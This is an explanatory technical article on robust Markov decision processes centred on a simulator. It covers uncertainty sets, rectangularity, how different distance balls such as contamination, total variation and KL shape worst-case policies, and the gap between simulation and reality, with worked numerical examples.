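# Robust Markov decision processes centred on a simulator, and the gap between simulation and reality

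## Decision processes, simulators and robust models

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions when the decision-maker knows only roughly how the environment will respond. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers took up around 1950 for problems such as managing an inventory. The MDP is now also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. A robust MDP replaces the ordinary MDP's single set of probabilities for what happens next with a collection of candidate sets, and the aim is to find a way of acting that does as well as possible under the worst of them. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, credit the framework to two papers of 2005,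 one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, though Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it to 1973. Panaganti and Kalathil apply it to programs that learn to act in a simulator and must then act in a world that the simulator describes imperfectly.

### The ordinary decision process

An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next (for a mobile robot, perhaps its position, speed and battery charge), and an action is something the decision-maker can do. At each step the decision-maker observes the state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), a number that measures how good the step was. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The transition kernel P consists of all these probabilities, with one distribution over next states for every pair of state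 and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

A policy, written π, is a rule for picking actions. The simplest policies assign one fixed action to each state, but a policy may also roll dice, or look back at everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

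$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the process stops at any given step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about a hundred steps ahead. Nearly every algorithm for these problems needs more computation or data as this horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows.

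The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state. The equation has exactly one solution, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state. This replaces a search over all policies, which are astronomically many even if we count only the simplest kind, with a small search over actions in each state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess at V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

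Grand-Clément uses a toy example that will be useful below. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead back to the start. If p is 0.8, the best policy is always to take action 1, and with γ = 0.9 that policy is worth about 3.79.

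### Training in a simulator

All of this assumes that P is known, but in reinforcement learning it is unknown, and the learner has to try actions and observe the results. This takes many trials, which, as Panaganti and Kalathil note, makes training directly on a real system expensive and potentially dangerous. It is also slow, since a real robot cannot practise faster than real time. Engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and a thousand copies can run at once, and then transfer it to the real machine.

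A simulator's settings never exactly match those of the real machine. Panaganti and Kalathil list sensor noise, action delays, friction and mass as quantities that can differ between a simulated mobile robot and the actual one. All of these differences change the transition kernel. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, then after the action "brake" the next state "stopped" is less likely than in the simulator, and "still sliding" is more likely. An unmodelled delay between command and movement shifts probability similarly. Panaganti and Kalathil attribute the mismatch to modelling approximations, real-world parameters that change over time, and possible adversarial disturbances. Careful calibration helps with the approximations but does much less about changes that happen afterwards, such as a wheel wearing down.

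The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs in the real environment. (Panaganti and Kalathil attach the name to the mismatch in parameters that causes the loss. The two usages sit side by side, and it seldom matters which one a writer has in mind.)

The size of the loss does not follow in any simple way from the size of the mismatch. In the toy example, suppose the simulator has p = 0.8 and reality has p = 0.2. The policy that the simulator recommends then earns about 0.95 instead of the 3.79 that the action it never takes would have earned. This error in p is large, but small errors can matter too, because the value of a policy adds up consequences over the whole horizon, and a slightly wrong probability at one step changes which states the later steps start from. Grand-Clément notes that when a kernel is estimated from data, it is unclear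 whether a policy that performs well for the estimate also performs well for other kernels, even close ones.

### A set of kernels and a worst case

The robust MDP takes this doubt into the model. In place of one kernel it has an uncertainty set 𝒰, the set of transition kernels that the real environment is assumed to follow. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst kernel in the set, and the problem is to find the policy for which this worst case is best:

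$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; V^{\pi}_{P}(s_0)$$

Here V with the subscript P is the value of π when the kernel is P. In most work on simulators, the set is a ball containing every kernel whose next-state distributions all lie within a radius ρ of the simulator's. The simulator's kernel is the centre model P°. Rewards could be uncertain too, but Panaganti and Kalathil treat them as known, arguing that the analysis would be similar and the number of samples would change only by a constant factor.

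An uncertainty set can represent two kinds of ignorance that are easily confused. Grand-Clément introduces it through a finite record of past transitions. One estimates P by averaging, draws confidence intervals around the estimate, and includes everything inside the intervals in the set. More data shrinks such a set. A ball around a simulator accounts for the difference between the simulator and reality. Collecting more simulator data does not reduce that difference, because it only describes the simulator more exactly.

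If a policy's robust value is 10 and the real kernel lies in the set, the policy earns at least 10 on average in reality. There is no such guarantee if the real kernel lies outside the set.

### The game against nature

Researchers commonly read the max-min formula as a zero-sum game between two players. The decision-maker first commits to a policy. An opponent, conventionally called "nature", then observes the policy and picks the kernel in 𝒰 under which it performs worst. Nature's gain is the decision-maker's loss. The opponent is a device for computing a minimum and does not imply that the real environment is hostile. A policy that performs well against this opponent performs at least as well under every other kernel in 𝒰.

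A policy may react to what it observes along the way, whereas nature, in the basic formulation, picks one kernel and keeps it. In the toy example, suppose the decision-maker knows only that p is either 0 or 1. Always taking action 1 has a worst case of zero. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees half of the good outcomes, which gives a value of about 2.37 at γ = 0.9. The decision-maker can do better by tossing the coin only once and learning p from the resulting state. From then on the good state is certain, which raises the guarantee to about 4.29. The best robust policy here therefore depends on history, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

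Such policies are awkward to store and hard to compute. Grand-Clément gives a proof that, for general uncertainty sets, even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. Efficient methods therefore require restrictions on the uncertainty set.

### Rectangularity

The usual restriction is rectangularity, the assumption that nature can choose the error at each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. Formally, 𝒰 is a product of sets 𝒰(s, a), one for each state-action pair, and nature picks one next-state distribution from each set. The name comes from the fact that in a rectangle, unlike in a disc, the range of the horizontal coordinate doesn't depend on the vertical coordinate.

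Under this assumption the robust value has a Bellman equation of its own:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Only the minimum is new. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes nature's choice as a local optimisation problem at the given state and action. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 10, 4 and 0, and the simulator gives these probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 7.8. If the set lets nature shift at most 0.1 of the probability, nature moves that amount from the best state to the worst, and the average drops to 6.8. The decision-maker repeats this calculation for every action and chooses the one with the highest worst-case value.

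Rectangularity allows the worst case to be solved one state at a time. It means that a table containing the most harmful distribution for each state-action pair is itself a member of 𝒰. All of those choices can therefore occur together, and the local minima jointly give the global worst case. If the errors were linked, the most harmful choice at one state might rule out the most harmful choice at another, and the equation would then describe a worse case than any kernel in 𝒰 could produce.

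Published accounts differ on what rectangularity guarantees. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021), citing the two 2005 papers, reports that the Bellman update needs rectangularity to be a contraction, meaning that it shrinks errors at every round. Grand-Clément proves that the update is a contraction for any compact (closed and bounded) set, rectangular or not. The iteration therefore converges for any such set, and rectangularity ensures that it converges to the robust value. Conversely, he proves that if the Bellman equation gives the robust value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, then the set must be rectangular, at least once all mixtures of its members are added.

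Several conveniences follow from it.

- Some optimal policy assigns a single fixed action to each state, and no policy that watches the environment and adapts has a better worst case.
- The order of play stops mattering. Nature does equally well if it has to move first.
- Nature gains nothing from changing the kernel as time passes. The guarantee therefore also covers a wheel that wears down on the job, so long as the kernel stays inside the set throughout.

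In the toy example, a single number p governed both actions, so a value of p that was bad for action 1 was good for action 2. Rectangularity removes this link, so nature can send both actions to the bad state, and the guarantee falls from 4.29 to zero.

A weaker version of the assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose independently in each state but links the errors of different actions within a state. In the toy example with p anywhere between 0 and 1, it preserves the coin-tossing guarantee of 2.37. A Bellman equation still exists when the set is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members), but each update now requires solving a small game. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that sometimes every optimal policy has to randomise. Most of the theory of learning from simulators uses the stronger version, and "rectangular" on its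 own will mean that one.

### Three ways to get data from a simulator

If P° is written out as a table, a computer can solve the robust Bellman equation by value iteration, much as in the ordinary case. Each round requires an extra minimisation for each state and action, and there are efficient methods for this with the common kinds of ball. But a simulator is normally a program that produces next states without listing their probabilities. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore assume that the learner knows the radius, which is a design choice, but must estimate the centre from samples. How hard this is depends on which samples the learner may request.

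The most permissive form of access is a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner can request N samples for every state-action pair and estimate each transition probability by the share of samples that landed in each next state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and N = 100, this takes a million samples. Panaganti and Kalathil assume this form of access. The user must be able to put the simulator into any state, including states that no sensible policy would reach.

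Some simulators can only run whole episodes. The learner begins in a starting state, chooses actions, and sees where they lead until the episode ends. To learn about a state far from the start, it must first find actions that lead there, so collecting data requires exploration.

The learner may instead have only a fixed log of transitions, recorded earlier under a policy it did not choose. It can count the transitions in the log and allow wider margins of error where the counts are low. If the log contains no instance of some action in some state, the learner cannot collect one.

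## Why the uncertainty set is a ball and the data come from its centre

The definition of a robust MDP leaves open the shape of the uncertainty set and the source of the training data. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) identify two assumptions that most work on learning in robust MDPs makes about these. The first is that the distributions available to nature at each state and action form a ball in some metric or divergence. (A divergence, unlike a metric, can change when the two distributions are swapped.) The second is that the training data come only from the MDP made up of the centres of these balls. Appel and Kosoy write that the typical motive is to train an agent in a simulation, which corresponds to the centre, and then deploy it in a physical environment. Their paper drops both assumptions.

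Both assumptions appear in papers from 2021 and 2022. Panaganti and Kalathil make them for a learner with a generative model, and Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, make them for a learner that has to run whole episodes. State transitions during training follow the centre model, but each policy is scored by its robust value, so the learner never trains in the environment that determines its score. Dong, Wang and colleagues suggest an unusual case in which a company trains policies on its own system for clients who, for privacy reasons, won't share details of where they will use them.

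Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, learn from one unbroken run of the centre model. The centre can be an inaccurate simulator, or a real environment that is easy to sample and resembles the one where the policy will work. Their uncertainty set, the R-contamination model, contains every distribution made by replacing a fraction R of the centre's distribution with any other distribution. The set amounts to a ball, though they don't define it by a distance, because it contains exactly the distributions in which no next state has lost more than a fraction R of its original probability.

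### The ball began as a confidence region

The founding papers addressed a different problem, in which there is no simulator and the data come from the process that the decision-maker wants to control. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the report that became his 2005 paper, starts from a decision-maker who has estimated the transition probabilities from historical data. Practice at the time ignored the statistical errors in such estimates, and the resulting policy could perform much worse than expected. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) have the same motive in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

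For each state-action pair, Iyengar draws a confidence region around the observed frequencies of the next states, a set built so that it contains the true distribution with a chosen probability ω. If one measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, statistical theory supplies the radius:

$$\rho = \frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n}$$

Here n is the number of recorded transitions from the pair, |S| is the number of states, and the numerator is the value below which a chi-square random variable with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom falls with probability ω. With three states and 95% confidence the numerator is 5.99. The radius is then about 0.03 after 100 transitions and 0.0003 after 10,000. (The formula is an approximation that improves with n, so it is least reliable where data are scarce.)

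Such regions replaced the cruder polytopes to which earlier authors, including Satia and Lave in 1973, had confined the transition probabilities. A polytope is a set with flat faces, such as the set defined by a lower and an upper limit on every probability. Iyengar objects that these authors did not say how to construct the polytope and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times the computation of the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui add, in the shorter companion paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that limits on individual probabilities can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. A box of limits has corners where many probabilities take their extreme values together, and a ball in a suitable divergence excludes these corners, which are rarely plausible given the data.

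The ball never fitted the data perfectly. For each action, Nilim and El Ghaoui begin with a single region covering all states, which limits how badly the whole table of probabilities may fit the data. The robust Bellman equation needs a separate set for each state, so they give each state the widest range it could have if every other state fitted the data perfectly. Nature can then reach the limit on misfit in every state at once. The enlarged set still contains the original region, so the guarantee still holds, but it is more pessimistic.

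Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use an observed history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance, say 95%. They then find the policy with the best worst case over that region. With at least 95% confidence, the policy will therefore do at least as well in the real process as in that worst case. The confidence level and the data determine the size of the region, so nobody has to guess a radius.

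One of the models in Nilim and El Ghaoui's companion paper already has the form that later authors use with simulators. It contains all distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of a "reference" distribution. Nilim and El Ghaoui give the estimate from data as an example of a reference, but the algebra would be the same for any other. The same algorithm runs unchanged with a simulator's distribution as the reference, and only the derivation of the radius doesn't carry over.

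### What a ball saves

A ball around the simulator's kernel needs only one further number, its radius. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a kernel consists of ten million probabilities, so setting a lower and an upper limit on each would take twenty million numbers. Panaganti and Kalathil note that the radius could differ between state-action pairs, which would require 10,000 values, but they use a single value for simplicity. When the radius is zero, the problem is the ordinary MDP for the simulator, and increasing the radius makes the policy more cautious.

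The minimisation inside the robust Bellman equation also takes little computation. The average value being minimised is a linear function of the next-state probabilities, and the usual balls are convex. Minimising a linear function over a convex set is relatively easy because every local minimum is also a global one. For balls, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the search over whole distributions to a search over a single number, whatever the number of states. They solve it by bisection, which halves the interval containing the answer at every step. If values go up to 100 and the user wants an accuracy of 0.0001, this takes about twenty halvings, each with one pass through the next states. They describe the extra computation needed for robustness as practically nil. That slightly understates it, since the ordinary update needs only one pass, but the overhead grows so slowly with the accuracy required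 that it seldom decides whether a problem is solvable. Dong and colleagues also reduce the search for their ball to one number. Under s-rectangularity, where the errors of different actions are linked within a state, their search involves one number per action.

The uncertainty set does not have to be a ball. For example, the user could list K possible kernels for nature to choose from. According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, this multiplies the computation by K. Someone would also have to supply the K kernels.

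An engineer might instead describe her doubts in physical terms, saying that the friction coefficient lies between 0.3 and 0.6. This is probably closer to how engineers think, but she then doesn't know the kernels in her set until she runs the simulator at other coefficients. Two popular techniques work roughly this way. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) describes domain randomisation as varying the simulator during training so that the agent meets a wide range of environments. Adversarial training adds an opponent that disturbs the transitions, and Wang and Zou point out that it relies on a simulator whose transitions the user can alter at will. With a ball, the user can leave the simulator as it is, because the centre and the radius determine every other member of the set.

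### Working out a kernel without sampling it

This property explains why data from the centre can be enough. In the earlier example, an action's next states are worth 10, 4 and 0 and have simulator probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ball lets nature move 0.1 of the probability. A learner that draws 1,000 samples from the simulator will see the three states about 700, 200 and 100 times. It can then estimate nature's choice by moving 100 of these counts from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The learner needs no data from an environment with those probabilities, and no such environment has to exist. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate of the whole worst-case kernel.

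Collecting training data only from the centre also keeps the learning problem manageable. Dong and colleagues remark that learning would be NP-hard if an adversary could also pick the transitions during training, citing a 2004 result by Even-Dar and colleagues about environments that may change without restriction. Here the learner trains in a fixed MDP, and the adversary enters only in the calculation.

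Wang and Zou call this situation "off-transition-kernel" learning, by analogy with off-policy learning, in which a program learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. Off-policy methods can become unstable when there are too many states to list in a table of values and the learner instead uses function approximation, a formula with adjustable parameters. The learner fits the formula mainly where the data are, then relies on it elsewhere. Wang and Zou expect the same instability here, and they report that in their experiments a standard method of this kind could diverge, meaning that its estimates failed to settle.

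Even with a table, data from the centre suffice only if they include enough samples from every state whose value the learner needs. To know that the third state is worth 0, the learner must do the same calculation there with samples from that state. The worst kernel may often visit a state that the simulator rarely visits. A generative model can supply samples from such a state on request, but in a single run the learner has to wait for them. The number of steps in Wang and Zou's guarantee grows in inverse proportion to the share of time that the run spends on its least-visited state-action pair, so the bound is ten times larger if that pair comes up once in 10,000 steps than if it comes up once in 1,000.

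Appel and Kosoy also require realizability for the simulation, meaning that the learner's class of models contains an exact description of the simulator. A table over all states meets this condition automatically if the simulator has few enough states. The condition may fail if the simulator is very complicated.

### A ball around an unknown centre

A learner that has only samples does not know the centre of the ball, and so does not quite know the ball either. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, ran into this difficulty when they tried to build a method that updates after each sample and never stores the kernel. They describe the set as the simulator's unknown distribution p plus an error x, and they fix in advance which errors nature may add. But p + x has to be a probability distribution, and whether a given x satisfies this depends on p. They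 therefore dropped the requirement and let nature use every error of the permitted size.

Suppose that in the simulator, braking on ice leads to "stopped", worth 10, with probability 0.05 and to "still sliding", worth 0, with probability 0.95. Nature may shift up to 0.1 of probability from one outcome to the other. In a proper ball it can shift only 0.05 from "stopped" to "still sliding", which makes sliding certain and brings the average to 0. In the relaxed set it can shift the full 0.1, so the "probabilities" become −0.05 and 1.05 and the average is −0.5, which is lower than the value of the worst outcome.

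The excess builds up over the horizon. Roy and colleagues measure it by β, the greatest distance from a member of the relaxed set to the nearest member of the true one (adding up the differences over all next states), and they prove convergence only if γ(1 + β) is less than 1. In the braking example β is 0.1, so the discount factor has to stay below 0.91, a horizon of about eleven steps. Meeting the condition does not ensure a useful answer either. The error that their theorem permits, relative to the largest optimal value, is

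$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01 the condition holds, barely, and the permitted error is 99 times the largest optimal value.

Wang and Zou object that the condition on the discount factor rules out the values near 1 that people use in practice. Their more basic complaint is that the relaxed set is no longer centred on the simulator. The reason for wanting robustness to kernels near the simulator was that it usually resembles the target environment, and that reason does not justify robustness to some other set. Their wording is slightly inaccurate, since Roy and colleagues still write every member of the relaxed set as p plus an error. But the permitted errors no longer depend on p, so some of the options available to nature may not be possible environments at all. The complaint holds if it is read as an objection to this change. Hwang and Hong similarly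 object that no analysis guarantees how close the relaxed set comes to the set it replaces.

Wang and Zou avoid the relaxation by using the R-contamination set. The worst-case average is then (1 − R) times the centre's average plus R times the value of the worst state. This formula depends on the centre only through its average, and a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average. Their method therefore needs no condition on the discount factor. Other balls lack such a simple formula, and learning with them takes more care.

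### Sampling error and simulator error

The move from historical records to simulators changed what the radius stands for. For example, a braking robot might stop with probability 0.80 in the simulator and 0.75 on the real floor. An engineer who has no data from the real floor draws samples from the simulator and computes a 95% confidence interval, as the founding papers might suggest. After 100 samples, the interval is roughly 0.72 to 0.88, which happens to include 0.75. After 10,000 samples, it narrows to 0.79 to 0.81 and excludes 0.75. More samples locate the simulator's probability more precisely, but they make the interval a worse uncertainty set for the real floor. If the samples had come from the real floor, the interval would have closed in on 0.75.

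For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as total variation, the two errors separate neatly. Write P for the real kernel, P° for the simulator's and P̂ for the estimate of P° from samples. At each state and action:

$$d(P, \hat{P}) \;\le\; d(P, P^\circ) + d(P^\circ, \hat{P})$$

The first term on the right is simulator error and the second is sampling error. In the braking example the simulator error is 0.05, so ρ must be at least 0.05 for the ball around the simulator to contain the real floor.

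The learning papers rightly treat the two terms differently. Panaganti and Kalathil build a ball around the estimated centre and give it the same radius however many samples they draw. Their theorems give the number of samples needed to deal with the sampling error. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues includes both terms. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to its estimate for each state and action. The bonus shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, while the radius in nature's minimisation stays fixed. So with unlimited data from the real process, the robust policy becomes the ordinary optimal one, but with unlimited data from a simulator, it still gives up some return to be cautious.

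Wang and Zou, like Panaganti and Kalathil, leave ρ to the user as a design parameter, and Hwang and Hong likewise call it a hyperparameter. This is reasonable in a paper about learning algorithms, which must take some things as given. Roy and colleagues use an older term, "confidence region", for the set around the simulator's probabilities. The term can mislead, because their definition includes neither a confidence level nor data from the real environment. Claiming that reality lies within ρ of a simulator requires evidence from outside the simulator, such as measurements on the real machine or knowledge of how far its friction can vary.

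The shape of the set also needs a new argument. For sampling error, statistical theory shows that a Kullback-Leibler ball is approximately right. No comparable theory covers a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient, an error that shifts probability in a particular direction at every state where the robot brakes. Hwang and Hong argue that an uncertainty set should reflect practical discrepancies and permit efficient computation, and that the sets of Roy and colleagues and of Wang and Zou do neither well enough. In their example, a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position, but both of those sets include kernels that send it anywhere in the state space in one step, and a worst-case method will prepare for such jumps. They propose allowing the worst-case kernel to add probability only to states that the simulator can reach from the current one under some action. This removes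 the impossible jumps, but it relies on the simulator to determine which jumps are impossible.

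## What each kind of ball lets the real environment do

A ball's radius has no meaning without a choice of distance, and different distances let the real environment differ from the same simulator in very different ways. In *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) run one learning algorithm with four distances (total variation, chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein), changing nothing else. Wang and Zou's contamination set is a fifth option. The user's choice among these can change the resulting policy.

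A single decision is enough to compare them. A robot can cross a room fast or slowly, and the crossing ends in one of three next states: the goal (worth 1), a delay (worth 0.5) or a fall (worth 0). The simulator gives these probabilities:

| Action | Goal (1) | Delay (0.5) | Fall (0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 |

If the simulator is right, the robot should go fast. The immediate rewards are the same for both actions, so a robust policy picks the action with the higher worst-case average. The simulator assigns zero probability to a delay after going fast and to a fall after going slow.

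A dual formula lets a program find the worst case by searching over a single number, as Nilim and El Ghaoui do, instead of over whole distributions. For each setting of that number, the formula gives a lower bound on the value under any distribution in the ball, and the highest of these bounds equals the worst case.

### Contamination, and why it amounts to impatience

In symbols, the contamination set of size R consists of all distributions (1 − R)P° + Rq, where q is any distribution over the states. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as letting nature perturb the transition arbitrarily with a small probability R, and recommends it for systems that suffer random disturbances, attacks or outliers. Nature's best q puts everything on the worst state, so the worst case needs no search at all:

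$$(1-R)\sum_{s'} P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \;+\; R\,\min_{s'} V(s')$$

With R = 0.2, fast drops to 0.72 and slow to 0.68. The minimum covers all states, even those the simulator never produces after the given action, so slow can now end in a fall. But both averages shrink by the same 20%, so fast is still better. Contamination never changes which of two actions is better if their immediate rewards are equal.

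It does change how much the future counts. Write m for the value of the worst state. The robust Bellman equation is then

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big] + \gamma R\,m$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, because nature can send the process to the same worst state from anywhere. A constant like this can't affect which action is best. To remove it, subtract c = γRm / (1 − γ(1 − R)) from every value and call the result W. Substituting V = W + c gives

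$$W(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)W(s')\Big]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the simulator, with γ(1 − R) in place of γ. The optimal robust policy for a contamination set is therefore the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) reaches a similar result by assuming a "fail state" whose value is zero. This assumption makes c zero, so the values agree as well as the policies.

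With γ = 0.99, the robot looks about 100 steps ahead. This falls to about 50 steps if R is 1%, 17 if R is 5%, and 5 if R is 20%.

Shortening the horizon can make the robust policy take a risk that the ordinary policy avoids. Suppose the robot can reach a goal worth 1 in five steps along a ledge, with a 10% chance of falling off and getting nothing, or in twelve steps by a safe detour. At γ = 0.99 the ledge is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵, about 0.86, and the detour is worth 0.99¹², about 0.89, so the ordinary policy takes the detour. With R = 2% the discount factor becomes 0.9702, the ledge is worth 0.77 and the detour 0.70, so the robust policy takes the ledge. The switch comes at an R of about 0.5%. The robust policy's choice is correct under the assumptions, because if every step carries a 2% chance of disaster, the seven extra steps of the detour are more dangerous than the ledge. But an engineer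 who wanted robustness because she distrusted the simulated ledge would be surprised to see the robot take it.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* presents the equivalence as an advantage, since it means that a smaller discount factor gives more robustness to changes in the environment. It adds that the original discount factor should still be used for setting constraint thresholds and for testing, because the smaller one is only a by-product of the robust objective. That seems right, and no other policy has a better worst case over the contaminated kernels. But anyone can obtain the same policy by running an ordinary algorithm with a lower γ. The set contains no information about which parts of the simulator are doubtful, so its only effect on the policy is to favour plans that take less time.

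Wang and Zou report that their robust version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, earned much more reward than the ordinary version after both trained on a wrong model. With enough data, ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) should find an equally good policy, so it is the natural baseline for this comparison.

The equivalence requires that nature can reach the same worst state from every state. If q may only include states reachable from the current one, as Hwang and Hong propose, the last term varies from state to state and no longer drops out.

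### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^\circ)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-P^\circ(s')\big|$$

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is never more than 1. In a ball of radius 0.2, nature moves 0.2 from the best next state to the worst. If the robot goes fast, it then reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and falls with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.70. If it goes slow, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5, is delayed with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.65, so it still chooses to go fast.

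Contamination with R = 0.2 also moves at most 0.2 of the probability, but it must take the same fraction from every next state, while total variation lets nature take all of it from the next states with the highest value. The contamination set of size R therefore lies inside the total variation ball of radius R. This makes total variation the more conservative of the two, because a larger set cannot have a higher worst case. For fast, the worst case is 0.70 under total variation and 0.72 under contamination. Wang and Zou note that one set contains the other, but wrongly conclude that total variation is less conservative.

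Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the dual formula, which they derive from a lemma of Iyengar's:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s')\,[V]_\alpha(s') \;-\; \rho\,\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}[V]_\alpha(s')\big)\Big\}$$

Here [V]_α is the list of values with every value above α reduced to α, and α ranges from the lowest value of any state to the highest. (In Panaganti and Kalathil's version, the maximum is over a whole vector with one entry per state.) When ρ is small, no value needs reducing, α is the value of the best next state, and the worst case is the simulator's average minus ρ times the gap between the best value and the worst. For slow this is 0.85 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.65.

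Cutting starts to matter once nature has taken all the probability from the best next state. With a radius of 0.8, nature takes all 0.7 of slow's goal probability and the remaining 0.1 from the delay. The average is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The formula gives the same result at α = 0.5, the value of the delay, which is the last state nature takes probability from.

As in the contamination formula, the minimum is taken over every state, so the ball can include strange environments. One of Panaganti and Kalathil's test problems has a gambler who bets on coin flips until she has $100 or nothing, and they set the total variation radius to 0.4. Their ball then includes an environment that moves 0.4 of the probability straight to bankruptcy after any bet, even if she has $50 and stakes $1.

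The minimum is also hard to compute when a program hasn't yet found the worst state. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) studies planners that build a partial tree of possible futures before each decision, where unexplored outcomes may change both the worst case and the preferred action. Its method tracks how much probability may belong to next states outside the tree, then uses the smallest and largest possible rewards to bound what that probability could contribute. Suppose the tree for slow contains the goal and the delay but no fall. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the part in the tree contributes at least 0.65, and up to 0.2 of the probability may be missing, so the robust value lies between 0.65 and 0.85. The interval closes once the tree covers every state. A planner that added states only by sampling the simulator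 would never close it, because the simulator never produces a fall after slow.

### Next states that the simulator never produces

If an engineer knows that the robot can't fall when it moves slowly, she can keep the total variation ball but require P(s′) to be zero wherever P°(s′) is zero. The minimum in the dual formula then covers only the next states that the simulator can produce after the action. Nature can still turn 0.2 of fast's goal probability into a fall, so fast stays at 0.70. For slow, at worst it can turn 0.2 of the goal probability into a delay, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The robot now goes slowly, even though the simulator and the radius are unchanged.

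Some balls have this restriction built in. Total variation, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler all belong to a family called φ-divergences (or f-divergences), which *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) defines as

$$D_\phi(P,P^\circ)=\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s')\,\phi\!\left(\frac{P(s')}{P^\circ(s')}\right)$$

The function φ is convex and zero at 1. It determines how much changing a next state's probability by a given factor contributes to the divergence. If the simulator gives a state probability zero, that factor is infinite, and the contribution is defined by convention as P(s′) times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. Whether the ball allows the real environment to reach such a state therefore depends on how fast φ grows.

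- For total variation φ(t) is |t − 1|/2, and the limit is ½. Nature can put probability on unseen next states at an ordinary price.
- For chi-square φ(t) is (t − 1)², and for Kullback-Leibler it is t log t. Both grow faster than t, so the limit is infinite. Even a tiny probability on an unseen next state puts the distribution outside the ball, whatever the radius.

The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) uses "popping" for an outcome whose probability goes from zero to positive in the worst case, and "suppressing" for one whose probability goes from positive to zero. It reports that total variation can do both and that Kullback-Leibler can only suppress. Swapping P and P° in the Kullback-Leibler divergence changes φ(t) to −log t and makes the limit zero. The swapped ball allows unseen next states but never lets nature remove a next state completely. The term "a KL ball" is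 therefore ambiguous unless a paper gives the order of the distributions, though papers on robust MDPs normally use the unswapped form.

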